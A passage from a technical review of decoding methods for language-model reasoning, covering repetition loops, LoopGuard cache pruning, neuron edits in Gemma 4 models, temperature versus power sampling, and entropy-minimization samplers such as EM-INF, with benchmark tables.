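LoopGuard deletes repeated passages from the attention cache during greedy decoding. It checks the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two signs appear and the repetition persists, it prunes the cache, keeping the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text, and some recent tokens from outside the loop.

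The timing and the choice of what to delete both matter. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, every response looped without the software. Constantly pruning the cache still left 79.8% of responses looping, using only the confidence signal left 35.4%, and the full system left 1.3%, with about five interventions per response. Most of these responses evidently need more than one deletion, since the model tends to start repeating again.

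With LoopGuard, responses averaged about 1,300 to 1,450 tokens instead of nearly 2,500, so the model usually stopped before the limit. Stopping is better than replacing exact loops with endless rewording, but the loop tests measured diversity and length, not whether the answers were right. On a separate test of questions that require combining facts from several documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 and the ordinary cache scored 50.5. That suggests the deletions needn't damage a response, but it doesn't show that greedy mathematical reasoning recovers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss repetition in varied wording.

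### Editing individual neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried to remove loops by changing a few of a model's internal parts, without further training. They worked mainly on Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. These loops occurred at the default temperature of 0.7, so near-greedy decoding didn't cause them.

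The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron in a chosen layer supported the repeated token, then tried zeroing, reversing or amplifying the highest-ranked neurons. In Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model, reversing one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in 128 responses to the prompts used to find that neuron. In new tests, loops fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses, because five were fixed but three new ones appeared. Fewer responses also ended naturally.

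Other edits did better. They changed two neurons in E2B, three in E4B, 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model, and three of the specialised subnetworks in the 26-billion-parameter model. Across the four models, these edits cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses to new prompts. But in the 26-billion-parameter model, random edits of the same size did about as well, and most of the new prompts were paraphrases of the ones used to choose the edits.

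The two larger models then ran with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens on three difficult lists. The table shows how 48 responses per setting ended.

| Model and setting | Repeating at the limit | Still correcting itself at the limit | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26 billion, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31 billion, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31 billion, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
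| 26 billion, edited, with a repetition penalty of 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31 billion, edited, with a repetition penalty of 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

Without the penalty, the edits roughly halved exact repetition, but fewer responses finished. The 31-billion-parameter model could spend thousands of tokens on the title of one episode, repeatedly proposing a name and rejecting it. The edits would have looked successful if only repeated text had been counted. Adding the penalty helped more responses finish, but it had much the same effect on the unedited 26-billion-parameter model, where 29 responses ended naturally with the penalty.

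Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the model hasn't stored the missing fact precisely enough to settle on it, and an edit against repetition can't supply the fact. Their experiments don't prove this, but it would explain why some remedies help much more than others. Antidoom can raise scores at low temperature when a better continuation is already among the model's likely tokens. If none of the likely tokens leads to an answer, the model is likely to stay stuck at any temperature. The researchers also disabled the parts of the 26-billion-parameter model that were most active during the endless corrections. This removed some late loops but caused new ones on prompts that had not caused loops before, perhaps because the model uses the same parts for ordinary checking.

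## Methods that sharpen the output distribution on purpose

Loops aside, sharper decoding is attractive for long reasoning because a long chain of thought gives a model many chances to go wrong. If each of 100 steps must be right and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, the whole chain is right 37% of the time. At 0.999 per step, it is right 90% of the time. If the model has only one wrong alternative at each step, lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.67 is enough to raise the per-step probability from 0.99 to 0.999.

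*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that when a problem needs a long chain of thought, making the model more deterministic at every step keeps its reasoning on track.

The calculation assumes that the right token is always the most probable one. Suppose instead that this is true at 99 of the 100 steps, but at one hard step the model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%.

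| Temperature | All 99 easy steps right | Hard step right | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.2 | Nearly 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Greedy decoding | Nearly 100% | 0% | 0% |

With these numbers, the best temperature is close to the 0.6 that DeepSeek recommends, but this is a coincidence, since a different mix of easy and hard steps would change the best temperature. In general, sharpening removes rare mistakes but makes a mistake more certain when it is already the model's most likely output.

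The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A reasoning model can sometimes notice a bad result and try again, which helps only if the next attempt is different. Given three attempts at the hard step, the model succeeds at least once 78% of the time at T = 1, 31% at T = 0.2, and never with greedy decoding. Real models can do worse at any temperature, because their mistakes tend to persist from one attempt to the next.

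### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

Low temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately. Another approach sharpens the distribution over whole responses by raising each response's probability to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives the power distribution. A temperature of 1/α applies the same power to each token's probability, but the two methods can favour opposite choices of next token.

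Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to six equally likely endings, so each complete response that starts with A has a probability of 0.1. B leads to a single ending, so that response has a probability of 0.4.

| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Whole responses, α = 2 | 27% | 73% |
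| T = 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Whole responses, α = 4 | 2% | 98% |

Squaring the probability of each whole response gives A a total weight of 6 × 0.1², or 0.06, and B a weight of 0.4², or 0.16. The temperature calculation instead compares 0.6² with 0.4², because it uses only the probabilities of the first token.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the difference comes from rescaling. Low temperature rescales the probabilities at every step. After A, squaring turns each ending's probability of 1/6 into 1/36, but rescaling immediately restores it to 1/6, so low temperature does not penalize A for its uncertain future. The power distribution rescales only once, over complete responses, so the penalty remains.

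That can help or hurt, depending on which responses are right. If B leads to the correct answer and A to six different mistakes, sharpening whole responses helps a great deal. But if the six endings are six ways of writing a correct solution and B leads to a common mistake, sharpening whole responses cuts the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 27%, while T = 0.5 raises it to 69%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) argues that power sampling can also conflict with methods that combine several answers, and changes the target distribution to keep the alternatives those methods need.

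### Power sampling

Computing the power distribution directly is infeasible for a language model, because the rescaling requires summing over every possible response. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) approximate it at α = 4 with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that start from one sample and repeatedly propose changes to it.

Their software first generates a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. It then picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything from there to the end of the block, and decides whether to keep the new version. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block, up to a limit of 16 blocks, or 3,072 tokens. If p is a text's probability under the model and q its probability of being proposed, the chance of keeping the new version is:

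```
min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])
```

Given enough attempts, this procedure produces samples from the power distribution. It needs no training and no way of checking answers.

Karan and Du compared it with unmodified sampling, low-temperature sampling, and models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

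| Model and test | Unmodified | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
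| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat low temperature in every row and came close to or passed GRPO in most. Low temperature alone still produced between 62% and 77% of power sampling's improvement over unmodified sampling in eight of the nine rows, so plain token-level sharpening can make a model much more accurate.

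These were short responses from models without long-reasoning training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 679 tokens with power sampling and 600 without it. The AIME tests in which greedy decoding caused many loops had a limit of 30,000 tokens. Karan and Du's main results don't include a count of loops or unfinished responses.

The method also takes a lot of compute for long responses. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling when responses average 679 tokens. With the same block size, their formula gives a factor of about 390 at 30,000 tokens. Keeping the number of blocks at 16 would limit the factor to 40, but each block would then be nearly 1,900 tokens long, and Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more attempts.

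Later work has tried to reduce this computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates how promising each candidate is by generating sample continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates several responses in parallel and periodically replaces those with lower weights with copies of those with the highest weights. It reports running 7 to 40 times faster than the original method and matching or beating it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

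### Power sampling on longer problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the original method with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They kept α = 4, 16 blocks and ten attempts per block. Their ordinary sampling used T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, which made it a stronger baseline than unmodified sampling. The last column shows the same models after reinforcement learning.

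| Model and test | Greedy | T = 0.6 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
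| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling helped on all three MATH-500 rows, but on the AIME it never clearly beat greedy decoding and scored far below reinforcement learning. Each greedy AIME score comes from a single run, so small differences from it mean little.

On the AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with power sampling, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is the most direct evidence so far that sharpening whole responses doesn't avoid loops. The increase in repetition can explain at most 6.4 points of the 10.2-point rise in responses without an answer, so there must also be another cause.

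The method's own acceptance rule may be partly responsible. When the software proposes text at a temperature of 1/α, as Karan and Du's does, the p^α terms in the rule cancel. What remains is:

```
min(1, product of Z over the new text / product of Z over the old text)
```

Here Z is the sum of the fourth powers of the token probabilities at one step. It equals 1 when one token has all the probability and about 0.16 when two tokens split it 60 to 40. The rule therefore favours text for which the probability was concentrated on few tokens at each step, regardless of its content.

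Suppose the current block ends in a 192-token loop, where each token has a probability of 0.999, and the software proposes replacing the loop with fresh reasoning of the same length that contains ten 60 to 40 choices and is otherwise certain. The software has about a 1 in 57 million chance of accepting the replacement, but it would always accept the reverse change, from fresh reasoning to the loop.

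Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there is a simpler one. If they also generated proposals at a temperature of 0.25, they were already sampling from a sharper distribution than in the comparison at T = 0.6, and that alone could have produced more loops. Counting the loops in ordinary sampling at T = 0.25 would distinguish the two explanations.

Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on MATH-500 mainly by making it answer more reliably on problems it could already solve. In eight attempts at each problem, the model solved 400 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Karan and Du had found that power sampling preserved diversity well, but they used different models and a different baseline.

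### More certainty or different choices

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain why sharpening did so little on the AIME. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, token by token, with the same model after reinforcement learning. Where the two models' most probable tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token. Everywhere else they sampled from the base model. Over 120 AIME problems from four years, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

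Part of that gain came from the first word. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Another version kept this opening and the same rule for choosing positions, but inserted the base model's most probable token instead of the trained model's. Accuracy reached only 14.7%.

Greater certainty at these positions thus added 1.5 points, and using the trained model's choices added another 3.7. Lowering the temperature can't supply those choices, since it never changes which token is most probable. This agrees with the results of Antidoom, which used training to change how a few tokens ranked in probability and afterwards got its best scores near greedy decoding.

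### Do the samplers reach their target?

The disappointing AIME results could mean that the power distribution is a poor target or that ten attempts per block are too few to get close to it. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined both possibilities and found that existing methods don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. As α grew, the original sampler got stuck in high-probability text and behaved much like a search that accepts only improvements. With *Power-SMC*'s method, the 64 parallel responses traced back to only 6 distinct earlier texts by the end.

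A much simpler procedure did almost as well as *Power-SMC*. It generates 16 responses at T = 0.25, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and replaces the rest with copies of them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% with low temperature, 70.6% with *Power-SMC* and 70.0% with the simpler procedure. Talwar and colleagues conclude that power samplers help by selecting probable text, which doesn't require matching the power distribution.

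Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely, using a response's log-probability under the original model as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, the best results of any method they tried on it. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH-500, below the 46.6% it reached with *Power-SMC*. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into responses that were far too short, and they report no score for it.

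An accurate version of the method should collapse in this way. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short responses tend to be more probable, as the empty response was in the three-token model described earlier. Karan and Du's responses didn't become shorter. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the samplers' failure to converge to the target distribution, which favors short answers. They limited responses to 1,564 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about loops that develop over tens of thousands of tokens.

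### Why the length rule matters

Once a loop has started, continuing it can be far more probable than fresh reasoning of the same length. A text's improbability is often measured in nats, as minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A thousand looping tokens with a probability of 0.999 each total about 1 nat, while a thousand tokens of fresh reasoning, at an average of 0.3 nats each, total about 300.

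Under ordinary sampling this doesn't make the loop more likely, because there are many more ways to continue with fresh reasoning, and their probabilities add up. If all the fresh continuations were equally likely, there would be about e^300, each with a probability of e^−300. Raising every probability to the fourth power reduces the combined weight of the fresh continuations to e^−900, while the loop's weight is e^−4. On these assumptions, the power distribution would give far more weight to the loop than to fresh reasoning of the same length, even if the model originally had only a one-in-a-billion chance of entering the loop.

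Sequence-level sharpening can favour a token because everything after it is predictable, which is useful when the predictable continuation is a sound proof and harmful when it is a loop. Token-level sharpening uses only the probabilities of the next token, so it enters a loop when the next looping token happens to be the most probable.

The outcome then depends on how the software treats length and unfinished responses. For example, a model might give three responses to one problem: a guess of 20 tokens at 1 nat each, a finished solution of 3,000 tokens at 0.3 nats each, and a response with 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.3 nats each followed by 29,000 looping tokens at 0.001 nats each.

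| Response | Total cost in nats | Average cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 20 | 1.0 |
| Finished solution | 900 | 0.3 |
| Loop until the limit | 329 | 0.011 |

Ranking by total probability selects the guess, and ranking by the average selects the loop. Discarding unfinished responses and then ranking the rest by the average would select the finished solution, although it could still select a loop that eventually ended.

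Talwar and colleagues ranked sets of complete low-temperature responses both ways. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the average gave 67.2% on MATH-500 and the total gave 62.6%, slightly below low temperature alone. Averaging therefore worked better for short responses, where a bias towards brevity was probably the bigger problem. With a budget of 30,000 tokens, loops could make averaging worse than using the total.

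### Lowering entropy during decoding

Agarwal and colleagues sharpen individual token choices by an amount that varies from token to token. Their method, EM-INF, adjusts the model's logits for the next token in 5 to 15 small steps that lower the entropy. It stops when the entropy reaches a floor, because going further would amount to greedy decoding. Floors between 0.1 and 0.5 work best. The software then samples from the adjusted probabilities, without changing the model itself.

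EM-INF was compared with an adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature at each step until the entropy falls to about half its original value or to a minimum value, whichever is higher. Both methods keep the most probable token ranked first. When the model is very uncertain, EM-INF can also reorder the tokens below it, which temperature can't do.

The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests, including the AIME, and the score on UGPhysics, a set of university physics problems. The baseline already used a temperature of 0.1.

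| Model and test | T = 0.1 | Greedy | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, UGPhysics | 18.6 | 18.8 | 23.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UGPhysics | 23.4 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 26.9 |
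| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UGPhysics | 17.5 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 20.4 |

Both methods beat greedy decoding in every row, even though greedy decoding is sharper. This complicates Agarwal and colleagues' explanation that the gains come from lower entropy.

The two methods may also sharpen the distribution less than the baseline does. A temperature of 0.1 turns a 60 to 40 preference into 98 to 2, while halving the entropy turns it into roughly 90 to 10, about the same as a temperature of 0.19. If the software samples from those probabilities without applying a further temperature, the two methods add randomness compared with the baseline. The gains could then show that moderate sharpening works better than extreme sharpening, which would support the advice against greedy decoding.

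Some of the most striking results come from small test sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 8.9% to 14.4% on the AIME with EM-INF, a difference of less than two problems out of 30. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 4.6% to 10.7% on the main problems. Each main problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the gain was about four problems.

None of the three models in the table was trained to write very long chains of thought, and the main results don't include output lengths or counts of loops and unfinished responses. So the experiments don't test the argument about determinism over long chains.

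Agarwal and colleagues also trained models with low entropy as the reward, without using any correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% on the mathematics tests when rewarded for low token entropy, compared with 42.1% when trained using GRPO with correct answers. The same approach did little for Llama-3.1-8B, and none of their training methods helped on a task of predicting an individual's values. They conclude that reducing entropy works only when a model's confidence correlates with correctness. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports improvements within as few as ten training steps, but finds that reducing the entropy objective past a certain point may harm reasoning.

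### How an entropy-based controller would treat a loop

In a loop, high confidence does not indicate correctness, because the entropy collapses towards zero while the model makes no progress. A controller that used low entropy as a sign of correctness would therefore give looping text an almost perfect score. If it also lowered the temperature whenever the model was confident, it would make the loop harder to leave.

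EM-INF, by contrast, would neither deepen nor interrupt an established loop, because it does nothing once the entropy is below its floor, and a 99.99 to 0.01 split, common in such a loop, is far below it. The danger comes earlier, when repeating a sentence and moving on are still about equally likely, because sharpening favours whichever option is slightly ahead. *Spectral Logit Sculpting* (2025) also rescales the logits only when entropy exceeds a threshold, so it too would leave an established loop unchanged.

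The rule in *p-less Sampling* (2025) would make loops harder to leave. It admits only tokens whose probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the chance that a random guess drawn from the model's distribution would be right. For a 60 to 40 split between two tokens, the threshold is 0.52, which excludes the second token. Whenever one token has more than half of the probability, no other token can reach the threshold, so the choice is greedy. The model would therefore be unable to leave a loop once each repeated token had a probability above 50%, whereas top-p at 0.95 would require 95%. The rule applies after temperature, so a high enough temperature could bring a token below 50% and make other tokens eligible again.

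Earlier work on adjustable temperature had other goals. *EDT* (2024) sets the temperature at each step based on the model's entropy and reports better results than fixed temperatures on several text-generation tasks. It also states that no single group of settings suits every task. That would be a problem in mathematical reasoning, where one response may include routine algebra, an uncertain choice of method and a loop.

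A power sampler can also use entropy to choose which text to regenerate. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that skips passages where the model is nearly certain and regenerates text around the uncertain points. Such a sampler would skip the inside of a loop but might regenerate the uncertain passage just before it. That is a better place to intervene, provided the acceptance rule didn't then favor the loop. Zhang and colleagues tried a related idea on the AIME, regenerating only at positions where a classifier predicted that reinforcement learning had changed the model most. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30.0% to 24.2%.

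No published test seems to have measured how an entropy-based controller changes the loop rate of a reasoning model with a long token budget. The closest evidence comes from LoopGuard, where far more responses still looped when its confidence signal was used alone than when it was combined with checks for repeated text. A controller could use the same checks to tell whether a confident model is calculating or looping, and raise the temperature or return to an earlier point only if the model is looping.
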